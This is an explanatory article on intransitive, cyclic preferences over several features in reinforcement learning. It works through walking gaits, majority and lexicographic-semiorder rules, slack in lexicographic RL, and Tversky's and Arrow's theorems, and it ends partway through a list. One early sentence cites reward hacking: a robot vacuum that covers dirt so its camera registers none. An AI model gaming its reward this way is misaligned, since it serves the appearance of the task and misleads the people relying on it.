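# Intransitive preferences over several features in reinforcement learning

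## Trajectories, features and preferences between them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a program that controls a robot or plays a game, learns how to act from trial and feedback. The feedback is normally a reward, a single number for each outcome, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. These numbers can represent people's preferences only if the preferences rank the outcomes from worst to best. Intransitive preferences do not, because someone who holds them may prefer x to y and y to z, yet prefer z to x. People who judge behaviour on several features at once, such as a walking robot's height, speed and stability, can arrive at intransitive preferences by ordinary rules.

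At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment (for a robot, roughly the positions and speeds of its joints) and takes an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, which may involve chance. A trajectory is the full sequence of states and actions in one run. Since both the policy and the environment can be random, one policy can usually produce many trajectories, some more probable than others. A feature is one measured quality of behaviour, such as average speed over the run, and a handful of features can summarise a trajectory thousands of steps long.

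### Why people compare behaviours instead of scoring them

*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, leaves the reward function for the user to write. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives four reasons why this is hard. First, the agent may find a way to earn reward without doing the task. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner that earns reward when its camera detects no dirt can cover the dirt up. Second, the reward often has to guide the agent towards the goal as well as define the goal, and designers struggle to balance the two. Third, some outcomes, such as a patient's death in a cancer-treatment problem, call for an infinitely negative reward, which classic algorithms cannot handle, so the designer picks an arbitrary finite number. Fourth, when several quantities matter, the designer has to set a rate of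 exchange between them that nobody may know.

A reward function can also be learned from human comparisons. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and asked which clip was better. Their algorithm fitted a reward function to the answers and trained the agent on it. On a set of simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched agents that had access to the true reward. Christiano and colleagues also taught a one-legged robot to do backflips, for which a reward formula is far from obvious, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their own time. They asked for comparisons rather than scores mainly because people found it much easier to compare clips consistently.

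Comparing trajectories moves the problem of combining features from the designer to the rater. For a simulated robot called Ant, for example, Christiano and colleagues told their raters to put standing upright first and, failing that, a high centre of the body, with speed to the right as the tie-breaker.

### Three gaits

Suppose a two-legged robot can walk in three ways, A, B and C, and each gait has three scores from 0 to 1, for how high the robot carries itself, how fast it moves and how stable it is. The scores below are invented, but Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated walker on the same three features in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*.

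| Gait | Height | Speed | Stability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.5 |

Gait A is tall and close to falling over, B is fast and low, and C is steady and very slow. If height, speed and steadiness count equally, each gait scores 1.5 and they tie. Other weights break the tie. Counting height double, for example, gives A 2.4, C 2.0 and B 1.6. Any choice of weights gives each gait a single score, so preferences based on these scores are always transitive.

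A more general way to describe a judge is to record the comparisons themselves. A preference function P gives, for each pair of options, the probability P(x, y) that the judge prefers x to y. The two probabilities for a pair add up to one:

P(x, y) = 1 − P(y, x)

The probability may describe one person whose answers vary, or a person drawn at random from a group. The definition is the same whether the options x and y are whole trajectories, policies or single moments of behaviour.

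It is often handier to work with a preference margin, a number M(x, y) that is positive when x is preferable, negative when y is, and changes sign when the two options swap places: M(x, y) = −M(y, x). A simple way to get one from a preference function is

M(x, y) = 2P(x, y) − 1

so that if 60% of people prefer x to y, the margin is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The margins below follow this convention. Colaço Carr and colleagues subtract one half from P instead, which halves every margin and leaves every sign as it was.

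A margin computed from choice frequencies measures how reliably people choose x over y, not how much better they think x is. If B were slightly faster than another gait and otherwise identical, everybody might choose B, and the margin would be 1. Colaço Carr and colleagues instead interpret M as the amount of utility someone would trade to observe x rather than y. The algebra is the same under both interpretations, but only the frequencies can be read directly from yes-or-no answers.

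### Cycles, indifference and incomparability

Preferences are transitive if x over y and y over z always bring x over z. A cycle is a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start. The three gaits produce one under the majority-of-features rule, which favours whichever option is better on more features. A is better than C on height and speed. C is better than B on height and stability. B is better than A on speed and stability. In margins:

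M(A, C) > 0, M(C, B) > 0, M(B, A) > 0

In a cycle, every pair has a definite winner, unlike in two other situations where a judge also fails to name a best gait.

One is indifference. A judge who adds up the scores finds all three gaits equally good, so every margin is zero. The other is incomparability, where the judge has no verdict, not even that the options are equal. Suppose a judge ranks one gait above another only if it Pareto-dominates the other, meaning that it is at least as good on every feature and better on at least one. No pair in the table meets this condition. A is taller than B, but B is faster than A, and in the other two pairs each gait also beats the other on some feature. Wirth and colleagues likewise name judgement on multiple criteria as a source of incomparable trajectories.

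A small improvement tells indifference and incomparability apart. Raise A's height from 0.9 to 0.95 and leave the rest alone. The judge who adds up scores was indifferent between A and B, so the extra 0.05 settles the matter and A now wins. The judge who waits for dominance still cannot rank the two, because B is still faster. (The cycle survives as well: A gains on a feature where it already beat both rivals, so no count changes.)

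The raters who worked for Christiano and colleagues had separate buttons for "tie" and "can't tell". A tie was recorded as a preference split equally between the two clips, while a "can't tell" was discarded. A preference function can't represent this difference, because P(x, y) must be a number for every pair, and the natural number for "can't tell" is one half, the same as for a tie. Anyone who models judges with a preference function has therefore assumed that they can compare every pair, even before asking whether their preferences form cycles.

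### When a single reward can reproduce the preferences

Suppose that a scalar reward r lies behind the margins, so that M(x, y) = r(x) − r(y) for every pair. Then for any three options the middle term cancels:

M(x, z) = M(x, y) + M(y, z)

Colaço Carr and colleagues state this as a necessary condition for margins to come from a reward, and it is also sufficient. For any reference option o, the reward can be defined as r(x) = M(x, o), because the condition then gives M(x, y) = M(x, o) + M(o, y) = r(x) − r(y). The reward is unique up to a constant added to every value.

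A cycle breaks the condition at once. Say each gait beats the next by 0.2. Adding M(A, C) and M(C, B) gives 0.4, so M(A, B) ought to be 0.4, but B beats A and the true value is −0.2. Nor does it help to give up on the sizes of the margins and ask only for a reward that puts the better gait of each pair higher. A over C, C over B and B over A would require

r(A) > r(C) > r(B) > r(A)

and no number is greater than itself.

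Margins of preference can fail to add up even when the preferences contain no cycle. Suppose x beats y by 0.2, y beats z by 0.2, and x beats z by 0.3. No reward has those differences, since 0.2 and 0.2 make 0.4, but the rewards 2, 1 and 0 put the three options in the right order. Christiano and colleagues require only the right order. By their definition, a reward generates a set of preferences if the person always prefers the clip with the greater total reward. For a finite set of options, such a reward exists whenever the preferences are transitive and complete, meaning that the person ranks every pair or calls it a tie. Practitioners fit models to comparisons that fall between matching the margins and matching only the order. One example is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring x to y depends only on the difference of their rewards. These models allow margins that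 do not add up, but not cycles.

Because agents in reinforcement learning face chance, a reward function has to match people's preferences between lotteries as well as their order of single outcomes, and that takes more than transitivity. For example, the rewards 2, 1, 0 and the rewards 10, 1, 0 put x, y and z in the same order. But they can lead to different choices when an agent is offered either y for certain or a coin flip between x and z. Under the first set of rewards, the coin flip is worth 1 on average, the same as y. Under the second, it is worth 5, so the agent will choose the coin flip.

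### Transitivity among the axioms for a reward function

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that the average of some utility function reproduces preferences between lotteries if and only if the preferences satisfy four axioms. Completeness requires a preference or indifference between every two lotteries. Transitivity rules out cycles. Independence requires that A is at least as good as B if and only if a coin flip between A and C is at least as good as the same coin flip between B and C. Continuity requires that if A is at least as good as C and C is at least as good as B, some lottery between A and B is exactly as good as C. The utility function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit.

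*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) applies the theorem to reinforcement learning. The hypothesis, which goes back to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, is that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. The four axioms are enough to define a reward as the change in utility from each new step, but computing it may require the agent's entire history. The paper adds a fifth axiom to get a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action (a Markov reward). Under this axiom, putting the same step before two different histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step. A Markov reward exists if and only if all five axioms hold.

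On transitivity, they say only that "no coherent goal can involve cyclical preferences", which stipulates what "coherent" means without arguing for it. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) point out that, by the theorem, a designer who writes down a Markov reward function forces the goal to obey all five axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate. They question completeness, because values such as happiness and justice may not be comparable, and independence, because it excludes some reasonable attitudes to risk, but they do not question transitivity.

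Many goals lack a reward function for reasons unrelated to preference cycles. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proved that in some environments no Markov reward can express the task. Bowling and colleagues retell one of its examples, which has two states and two actions, and where the acceptable policies are exactly those that take different actions in the two states. They trace the failure to express this task to their fifth axiom.

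Preferences that no reward function can represent may still have an optimal policy. In *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2024) study preferences between probability distributions over trajectories in problems with a finite number of steps. They call a policy optimal if, from every history the agent could reach, no other policy leads to a strictly preferred distribution. They prove that a deterministic optimal policy exists whenever the preferences are complete, transitive and consistent, even if they are not continuous. Consistency is one half of independence. It requires that if one distribution is at least as good as another, it remains so after both are mixed with the same third distribution, though a strict preference may become a tie.

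Suppose the robot's goal is to maximise average height, using average speed only to break ties. If we add to the table a gait A′ that matches A except that it is slower, say (0.9, 0.3, 0.1), then A beats A′ and A′ beats B. Continuity would require a lottery between A and B that is exactly as good as A′. No such lottery exists, because any chance of B brings the average height below 0.9, and with no chance of B the lottery is just A, which is better than A′. So no expected reward represents this goal, even though an optimal policy exists.

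Complete and transitive preferences do not guarantee that any policy is optimal throughout a run. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup construct a case in which an action counts as good if the run is certain to begin with a particular opening, and as bad otherwise. At the start, the agent cannot be certain of the opening, so the best plan never takes the action. Once the opening has occurred, the best plan takes it, so no policy is optimal both before and after the opening.

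But their theorem assumes transitivity, so it does not apply to the three gaits under the majority-of-features rule. Under that rule, B beats A, C beats B, and A beats C, so whichever gait the robot settles on, another beats it. The tie-breaking goal has a best behaviour but no reward function, whereas the cyclic goal has neither, at least if "best" means a single gait that is at least as good as every other.

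## Rules that compare feature by feature, and which of them cycle

A judge applying the majority-of-features rule only needs to see which of two gaits is higher, which is faster and which is steadier. The sizes of the differences do not matter, so the judge never has to decide how much speed makes up for a given loss of height. But this also means that a gait slightly better on two features beats one that is far better on the third. For example, (0.51, 0.51, 0.1) beats (0.5, 0.5, 0.9). Many of the feature-by-feature rules that do take size into account also cycle.

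### Majority of features

Give each feature i a positive weight wᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1, and let sign(d) be 1 if d is positive, −1 if it is negative and 0 if it is zero. The rule is then

M(x, y) = Σ wᵢ sign(xᵢ − yᵢ)

The margin is the total weight of the features on which x is better, minus the total weight of those on which y is better. If each feature has a weight of one third, each option in the cycle of A, B and C beats the next on two features and loses on one, a margin of one third. Colaço Carr and colleagues credit May (1954) with the observation that such preferences often cycle. In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May used it to argue that utility theory cannot describe many economic preferences even approximately.

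The cycle does not depend on equal weights. Suppose height has weight 0.4, speed 0.35 and stability 0.25:

| Comparison | Height | Speed | Stability | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | −0.4 | +0.35 | +0.25 | 0.2 |
| C over B | +0.4 | −0.35 | +0.25 | 0.3 |
| A over C | +0.4 | +0.35 | −0.25 | 0.5 |

Each winner loses on exactly one feature, so its margin is 1 minus twice the weight of that feature. The three margins add up to 3 − 2 = 1 whatever the weights are. Margins from a scalar reward would add up to 0, so no choice of weights can make these margins match those of a scalar reward.

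Some weights produce an order that a reward can match. If height has weight 0.6 and speed and stability have 0.2 each, A beats C by 0.6, C beats B by 0.6 and A beats B by 0.2. Speed and stability together weigh less than height, so height alone determines the order of the gaits. The same happens whenever one feature has more than half the weight. But with four or more features, gaits that are exactly equal on the heavy feature can still form a cycle, because the remaining features then determine the preferences among them.

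This argument assumes that each feature ranks the options from worst to best. In Reacher-NT, a task for a simulated two-jointed arm, Colaço Carr and colleagues give a weight of 0.3 to the distance of the fingertip from the centre and 0.7 to the angle of the first segment, so the angle always determines the preference. The preferences still cycle, because the task favours angles further counter-clockwise and angles wrap around. If an angle beats any other that lies less than half a turn behind it, then 120 degrees beats 0, 240 beats 120, and 0 beats 240.

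The result of a vote also depends on how the designer divides behaviour into features. If the list contains both average speed and distance covered, in runs of equal length, it counts the same feature twice. With four equal votes, B beats A and A beats C by three to one, while B and C tie at two all. This removes the cycle and leaves B as the only gait that no other gait beats. The result is still not fully transitive, since B beats A and A beats C, but B only ties with C. A third name for speed would give it three of the five votes and rank the gaits by speed. Double counting affects a weighted sum too, but a sum still gives some ranking, whereas under the majority rule the list of features can determine whether there is a ranking at all.

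One might hope to get rid of cycles by first discarding every gait that another gait Pareto-dominates. This can work if a gait outside the cycle dominates the gaits in it, as (1, 1, 1) would dominate A, B and C. But the gaits in a three-way cycle never eliminate one another, because no member of such a cycle dominates another. To prove it, suppose that x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, and that one of the three dominates another. A dominated option never beats the option that dominates it, so the dominating option must be the winner of its pair. Call it x and the loser y, which is harmless because the cycle looks the same from every member. Since x is at least as good as y on every feature, x does at least as well as y against z on every feature:

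M(x, z) ≥ M(y, z) > 0

So x beats z, which contradicts the assumption that z beats x. The proof holds for any number of features and any positive weights, with or without ties.

Longer cycles can contain a dominated option. If we add a gait A⁻ = (0.8, 0.4, 0.05), which is worse than A on every feature, then A beats A⁻, A⁻ beats C, C beats B and B beats A. But removing A⁻ leaves the original cycle of three.

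### Dominant feature

Colaço Carr and colleagues built another task with cyclic preferences, Walker2d-NT, for a simulated two-legged walker. In the main text, they describe its preferences as a best-two-out-of-three rule, which is the majority rule with equal weights. But the code in their appendix implements a different rule that counts only each option's highest-scoring feature.

The code first turns three readings into scores. Height is the height of the torso minus 1, divided by 0.3. Speed is the forward speed divided by 2. Stability is 0.5 minus the tilt of the torso, divided by 0.5. Scores below 0 become 0 and scores above 1 become 1. The walker then gets the label "high", "fast" or "stable" according to its highest score, and a fixed table compares the labels:

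| | against high | against fast | against stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| fast | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| stable | 1 | −1 | 0 |

So high beats fast, fast beats stable and stable beats high, as in rock-paper-scissors. In symbols, if ℓ(x) is the label of x and T is the table,

M(x, y) = T(ℓ(x), ℓ(y)), where ℓ(x) = argmaxᵢ xᵢ

The code compares single moments of a run, but the rule also works on the scores of the three gaits. Gait A is high, B is fast and C is stable, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Majority rule gives the opposite result for each pair.

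The two rules can also agree. Swapping the two lower scores within each gait gives A = (0.9, 0.1, 0.5), B = (0.5, 0.9, 0.1) and C = (0.1, 0.5, 0.9). The labels and the dominant-feature cycle stay the same, but the majority cycle reverses. A now beats B on height and stability, B beats C on height and speed, and C beats A on speed and stability. The direction of the majority cycle depends on each gait's second-best feature, which does not affect its label.

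Cycles under the majority rule depend on how the features rank the options, and many sets of options produce none. Under the dominant-feature rule, the designer writes the cycle into the table, so it appears whenever all three labels occur. A table in which high beats fast and stable, and fast beats stable, would never produce a cycle.

With any table, the rule can favour an option that is worse on every feature. For example, a walker that scores (0.1, 0.1, 0.2) beats one that scores (0.9, 0.8, 0.8) by the full margin of 1, because the first gets the label "stable" and the second gets "high". In the simulator's units, the winner is 1.03 metres tall, moves at 0.2 metres per second and leans by 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees). The loser is 1.27 metres tall, moves at 1.6 metres per second and leans by 0.1 radians.

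Ties between scores lead to stranger results, because an argmax function normally returns the first of several equal maxima and height comes first in the code. A walker that crouches at 1 metre or less, makes no forward progress and leans by at least 0.5 radians scores (0, 0, 0), so it is labelled "high" and beats every walker labelled "fast". A tall, quick and perfectly upright walker scores (1, 1, 1) and is also labelled "high", so these two walkers tie. Both lose to the leaning walker from the earlier example.

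The labels also depend on the scales. Gait A has a speed score of 0.5, or 1 metre per second. If the code divided speed by 1 instead of 2, gait A would score 1 for speed and count as fast. This change would not affect the majority rule unless clipping created new ties, because doubling every speed score does not alter which gait is faster.

Walker2d-NT is still a reasonable test of whether an algorithm can cope with a cycle, since the task has one. But the rule is hard to defend as a model of how a person would judge walking on three features, and results on this task are not evidence about the majority rule.

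### Small differences and the lexicographic semiorder

The majority rule needs at least three features to produce a cycle. With two features of equal weight, an option wins only if it is better on one and at least as good on the other, and with unequal weights the heavier feature decides. *Intransitivity of Preferences* (Tversky, 1969) gives a rule that cycles with only two features.

A judge using a lexicographic order might, for example, compare two gaits by speed first and look at stability only if the speeds are equal. This order is transitive, but the slightest advantage in speed outweighs any advantage in stability. *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* (2021) presents Tversky's rule, the lexicographic semiorder, as a remedy for this drawback. Under this rule, the judge ignores differences in speed up to some threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, the judge picks the faster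 gait if the speeds differ by more than 0.25, and otherwise the more stable one.

The gaits A, B and C do not cycle under this rule. Their speeds are at least 0.4 apart, so speed decides every pair and the order is B, A, C. But consider three gaits that are closer together:

| Gait | Speed | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| E | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| F | 0.2 | 0.7 |

D and E differ in speed by 0.2, which is below the threshold, so E wins on stability. F beats E for the same reason. D and F differ by 0.4, so D wins on speed. The rule therefore ranks F over E, E over D, and D over F, which is a cycle.

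Each step in the rule has a sensible reason. Tversky imagines an employer who values intelligence far more than experience but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. The employer counts one applicant as brighter only if their scores differ by more than 3 points, and otherwise chooses the more experienced applicant. A robot designer might treat readings from a noisy speed sensor the same way.

Small steps can also add up to a difference that matters. In another of Tversky's examples, a customer plans to buy the simplest version of a car for $2,089. Power steering raises the price to $2,167, which seems a negligible increase, and a radio for $47 and power brakes for $64 seem worthwhile too. Further extras raise the price to $2,593. The customer may then prefer the simplest car, because $504 is too much for all the extras together.

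The trouble is that "about as fast as" is not transitive. D is about as fast as E, and E is about as fast as F, but D is not about as fast as F. Under any rule that treats close values as equal, a series of steps that each count as no difference can span the whole scale. If options that differ at all always differ by a noticeable amount, as *A characterization of lexicographic preferences* supposes for some real decisions, a judge does not need a threshold and can use the plain lexicographic order.

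*An analysis of machine learning approaches for enhancing decision-making* (2026) uses a version of the lexicographic semiorder to generate artificial choices. This version has a threshold of 0.2 on every feature and chooses at random when no difference exceeds it. Given D, E and F, it would choose at random in the two close pairs but still choose D over F. These two ties and one strict preference are intransitive but do not form a cycle.

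### Fixed targets and slack in reinforcement learning

A threshold need not lead to cycles if it is a fixed point on the scale instead of a distance between two options. Suppose a designer wants a certain speed and does not care about extra speed. The judge lowers any speed above the target to the target, compares these clipped speeds, and looks at stability only if they are equal. With a target of 0.35, D and E both count as 0.35 and F as 0.2, so stability puts E ahead of D and the order is E, D, F. With a target of 0.5, only D reaches the target, and the order is D, E, F.

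The judge's preferences cannot cycle, whatever the target speed, because it computes each gait's clipped speed and stability independently of the other gaits, then ranks the gaits by clipped speed and breaks ties by stability. "Both at or above the target" is also a transitive relation, unlike "within 0.25 of each other".

Reinforcement learning has methods of both kinds. In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) illustrate the difference with two instructions to a driver. "I need to get there in 30 minutes" sets a fixed threshold, while "I need to get there at most 20% slower than the fastest I could" sets a slack, a permitted distance from the best achievable result. Their definition uses fixed thresholds. The user ranks the objectives and gives a threshold for each except the last, and the agent compares the clipped values in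 order of importance. By the argument above, this order is transitive.

*Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the corresponding formula for actions. For each objective i, an agent estimates the total future reward Qᵢ(s, a) from taking action a in state s. It then caps this estimate at a threshold τᵢ, using min(τᵢ, Qᵢ(s, a)), so that all values above the threshold count as equally good.

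In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) use slack. Their agent starts with all the actions available in a state and goes through the objectives in order. At each objective it keeps only the actions that satisfy

Qᵢ(s, a) ≥ max Qᵢ(s, a′) − slack

where the maximum is over the actions that are still in play. It then picks at random from whatever is left at the end. Two more recent works filter actions in much the same way: *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Stochastic Shortest Path with Mixed Max-Sum Costs* (2025), which minimises costs instead of maximising rewards, and *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), which drops the slack for the last objective.

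Suppose the actions are D, E and F, with a slack of 0.25 on speed and none on stability. Offered only D and E, the agent keeps both and picks E. Offered E and F, it picks F. Offered D and F, it discards F, whose speed of 0.2 is below 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35, and picks D. When only two actions are offered, the slack rule is identical to the lexicographic semiorder, so it produces the same cycle.

Despite the cycle, the agent can always choose. Offered all three actions, it discards F, keeps D and E, and picks E for its stability. The cycle still shows when D becomes unavailable, because the agent then switches from E to F even though it would not have picked D. This happens because D is the fastest action, and the agent judges the others against the fastest one available.

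If the designer measures the slack once, from the best of a fixed set of options, it works like a fixed target. Here the best speed is 0.6, the target is 0.35, and the order is E, D, F, with no cycle. An agent that filters actions state by state instead measures the slack from the best action in each state, so its target changes from state to state.

Skalse and colleagues prove that their method finds a lexicographically optimal policy, but one condition is that the slack is smaller than the gap between the values of any two actions. For D, E and F, the slack would have to be less than 0.2, so no two speeds would count as close and the rule would reduce to the plain lexicographic order D, E, F. They call this condition quite strong because the designer generally cannot know the gaps in advance. For larger slacks, they give a weaker guarantee for the two most important objectives. In the long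 run, the policy falls short of the optimal one on each by at most the slack divided by 1 − γ, where the discount factor γ is the weight of the next step's reward relative to the present one's. With a slack of 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the shortfall is at most 1, out of a possible 100 if each step earns between 0 and 1.

Fixed thresholds avoid pairwise cycles but require the user to know more. *LPPG-RL* (2025), which proposes its own lexicographic method, objects that some existing ones require the user to set thresholds to suit the scale of the rewards and tune them repeatedly. Someone who does not know how fast a robot can walk may find it easier to ask for "nearly as fast as possible" than for 1.2 metres per second.

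A transitive order can also be hard to learn. Q-learning, the standard way to estimate the values Qᵢ, relies on an equation in which the best action depends only on the current state and what may follow it. Tercan and Prabhu point out that this equation fails for thresholded objectives. For example, a robot that has already covered its target distance can slow down to stay stable, while a robot in the same position that started later cannot. As a result, they say, existing variants of Q-learning perform poorly on many such problems. Tercan and Prabhu instead adjust the policy directly to improve the most important objective still below its threshold while protecting higher-ranked objectives.

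### Additive differences

The majority rule and the lexicographic semiorder are both cases of a general scheme that Tversky called the additive difference model. The judge takes the difference between the two options on each feature, applies a function φᵢ that converts the difference into an advantage or disadvantage, and adds up the results:

M(x, y) = Σ φᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)

Each φᵢ satisfies φᵢ(−d) = −φᵢ(d), so the margin changes sign when the options swap places. (Tversky first converts each score into a subjective value. The scores here stand for such values.)

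If φᵢ(d) = wᵢd, the total is the difference between two weighted sums. If φᵢ(d) = wᵢ sign(d), the rule is the majority rule. The rule is a lexicographic semiorder if the function for speed is 0 for differences up to 0.25 and 2 for larger ones, and the function for stability is d itself. Differences in stability never exceed 1, so speed decides whenever its function is not 0. The margins in the cycle are then 0.2 for E over D, 0.2 for F over E, and 2 − 0.4 = 1.6 for D over F.

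The dominant-feature rule does not fit the scheme, because under that rule an option that is at least as good on every feature can lose, which is impossible in the scheme as long as no φᵢ ever decreases. Under the same condition, the proof that no member of a three-way cycle dominates another carries over, because it relies only on a better score never reducing the margin.

Tversky gives several reasons to expect people to compare options feature by feature. Two speeds are in the same unit, so comparing them is easier than weighing a speed against a height. A judge can also cancel out differences that are roughly equal and think only about the rest. He also argues that presentation matters. Voters are more likely to form an overall impression of each political candidate if the candidates present their whole programmes separately, and more likely to compare them issue by issue if the candidates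 take turns on one issue at a time.

The three gaits show how the shape of φ produces cycles. B differs from A by −0.8 on height, +0.4 on speed and +0.4 on stability. The differences between C and B, and between A and C, are the same three numbers in another order. If the same function φ applies to every feature, all three margins are therefore equal:

M(B, A) = M(C, B) = M(A, C) = 2φ(0.4) − φ(0.8)

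| φ(d) for positive d | φ(0.4) | φ(0.8) | 2φ(0.4) − φ(0.8) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | all three tie |
| √d | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.37 | B over A, C over B, A over C |
| 1 (the sign function) | 1 | 1 | 1 | B over A, C over B, A over C |
| d³ | 0.064 | 0.512 | −0.384 | A over B, B over C, C over A |

A judge who takes the square root of each difference gives two moderate advantages more weight than one large one and gets the majority cycle, while a judge who cubes each difference gives the large one more weight and gets the opposite cycle. Both judges use all the information about every feature. Most earlier explanations of intransitive choice, including the lexicographic semiorder, assumed that people switch attention from one feature to another and ignore some of the information. Tversky stresses that cycles can occur without this. Birnbaum and Schmidt (2010) also count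 regret theory as an additive difference model. In that theory, people compare what two gambles would pay in each possible circumstance, so the circumstances take the place of features.

### Tversky's theorem

Tversky proved exactly when an additive difference rule is transitive. He assumes that every φᵢ is continuous and strictly increasing, and he counts only features that take more than one value. The options must also be varied enough to produce the differences that the proof uses. The answer then depends on the number of features:

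- With one feature, the rule is always transitive.
- With two features, it is transitive if and only if φ₁(d) = φ₂(td) for some positive number t.
- With three or more features, it is transitive if and only if every φᵢ is linear, meaning that φᵢ(d) = tᵢd for some positive tᵢ.

With one feature, the option with the higher score always wins, so the rule just ranks the scores.

For two features, suppose that gaining a on the first exactly makes up for losing b on the second, so that φ₁(a) = φ₂(b). Repeating this trade gives an option that ties with the one before it. If ties are transitive, the last option must also tie with the first, so φ₁(2a) = φ₂(2b), and the same holds for any number of repetitions. It also holds for fractions of the trade. For example, half of a must trade for half of b, because otherwise two such trades would not amount to a for b. Continuity extends this to trades of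 every size. The rate of exchange between the features, t = b/a, is therefore the same for small and large differences, which is the condition in the theorem.

The functions may still be curved. If φ(d) = d³ for both features, an option wins when the cube of its gain on one feature exceeds the cube of its loss on the other. That happens exactly when the gain exceeds the loss, so the rule ranks options by the plain sum of their scores.

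With three features, two small advantages can stand against one large disadvantage, and curvature starts to matter. The two-feature result applies to each pair, since the third feature can be held equal. By changing the units of the features, one can make every rate of exchange one to one, and then a single function φ serves for all three. Now take any three scores, high, middle and low, and arrange them as in the original table: A is (high, middle, low), B is (low, high, middle) and C is (middle, low, high). If a is the step from middle to high and b the step from low to middle, then

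M(B, A) = M(C, B) = M(A, C) = φ(a) + φ(b) − φ(a + b)

The gaits cycle in one direction if this number is positive and in the other if it is negative. Transitivity therefore requires φ(a + b) = φ(a) + φ(b) for every a and b, and the only increasing functions with this property are linear. With more than three features, the same argument applies to any three of them while the others stay equal. Conversely, if every φᵢ is linear, the rule compares weighted sums and cannot cycle. In his own proof, Tversky uses ties to derive the same equation.

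The theorem leaves few alternatives to the weighted sum. With two features, a transitive rule may use curved functions, but it still ranks the options as some weighted sum would. With three or more, the margins themselves must be differences of weighted sums, so the response to differences cannot be curved. For example, a gap of 0.8 cannot count more than twice as much as a gap of 0.4. The judge may still value the first metre per second of speed more than the next, because the weights apply to subjective values.

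The theorem does not apply to the majority rule, because the sign function jumps at zero and is flat elsewhere. With two features, the majority rule uses the same function for both, which would satisfy Tversky's two-feature condition, but its ties are not transitive, since (0.6, 0.6) ties with (0.9, 0.1), which ties with (0.5, 0.5), while (0.6, 0.6) beats (0.5, 0.5). With three features, the majority rule can cycle, as the gaits show. The step function in the lexicographic semiorder also jumps, so the theorem does not cover that rule either, and Tversky treats it as a limiting case of the model.

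A nonlinear rule does not cycle on every set of options. The theorem implies that transitivity fails somewhere in the full range of possible options, but a robot with only a few gaits may have none that form a cycle. Tversky warns that an experimenter who does not know the shape of the functions may find the failure very difficult to locate.

Tversky extends the model to judges whose answers vary by supposing that

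P(x, y) = F(M(x, y))

where F is an increasing function that turns the margin from the additive difference rule into a probability. If there are three or more features and the majority choices are transitive, the theorem makes every φᵢ linear, and P(x, y) then depends only on the difference between two weighted sums. When F is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model with a weighted sum of the subjective values as its reward.

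## What combining objectives without cycles requires

Tversky's theorem concerns rules that add up differences between features. There is a more general result in voting theory, which studies how to combine several people's rankings into one. If we treat each feature as a voter, this result shows what a rule for comparing gaits must give up to avoid cycles.

### Features as voters

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet found that majority votes can form a cycle even when every voter has a transitive ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) illustrates this with three voters and three candidates, here called X, Y and Z. The three features rank the three gaits in the same pattern:

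| Voter | Ranking of candidates | Feature | Ranking of gaits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X, Y, Z | Height | A, C, B |
| 2 | Y, Z, X | Stability | C, B, A |
| 3 | Z, X, Y | Speed | B, A, C |

Two of the three voters prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. Replacing X with A, Y with C, and Z with B gives the majority-of-features cycle, in which A is preferred to C, C to B, and B to A. May drew this parallel in 1954 to explain why people's choices between pairs of options often cycle.

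The parallel also makes it easy to confuse two sources of cycles: a single judge who weighs several features, and a group of judges who disagree but each have transitive preferences. Suppose one rater looks only at height, another only at speed and a third only at stability. Two of the three prefer B to A, so the margin is 2 × 2/3 − 1 = 1/3. A single judge who applies the majority rule with equal weights produces the same margin for this pair and for the other two. Someone who sees only the margins therefore can't tell the group from the single judge. Sorting the answers by rater would distinguish them, because no rater in the group gives answers that cycle.

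Shelton (2000), in *Balancing Multiple Sources of Reward in Reinforcement Learning*, treats agents with several goals and agents with several users as one problem, and warns that merging the rewards into a single number can discard vital information. With several users, a designer can fit a separate reward to each person before deciding how to settle their disagreements. This isn't possible with a single judge whose preferences cycle, because there are no separate people to fit rewards to. Even with several people, training methods for language models usually skip this step. According to Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, these methods treat the people who compare outputs as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a common truth.

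### Arrow's theorem for features

The economist Kenneth Arrow asked in the early 1950s whether any rule could do better than majority voting. He listed conditions that a good rule should meet and proved that no rule meets them all. For features, the conditions are:

- Any pattern: the rule works for every possible combination of rankings by the features.
- Ranking: the result is always complete and transitive, though it may contain ties.
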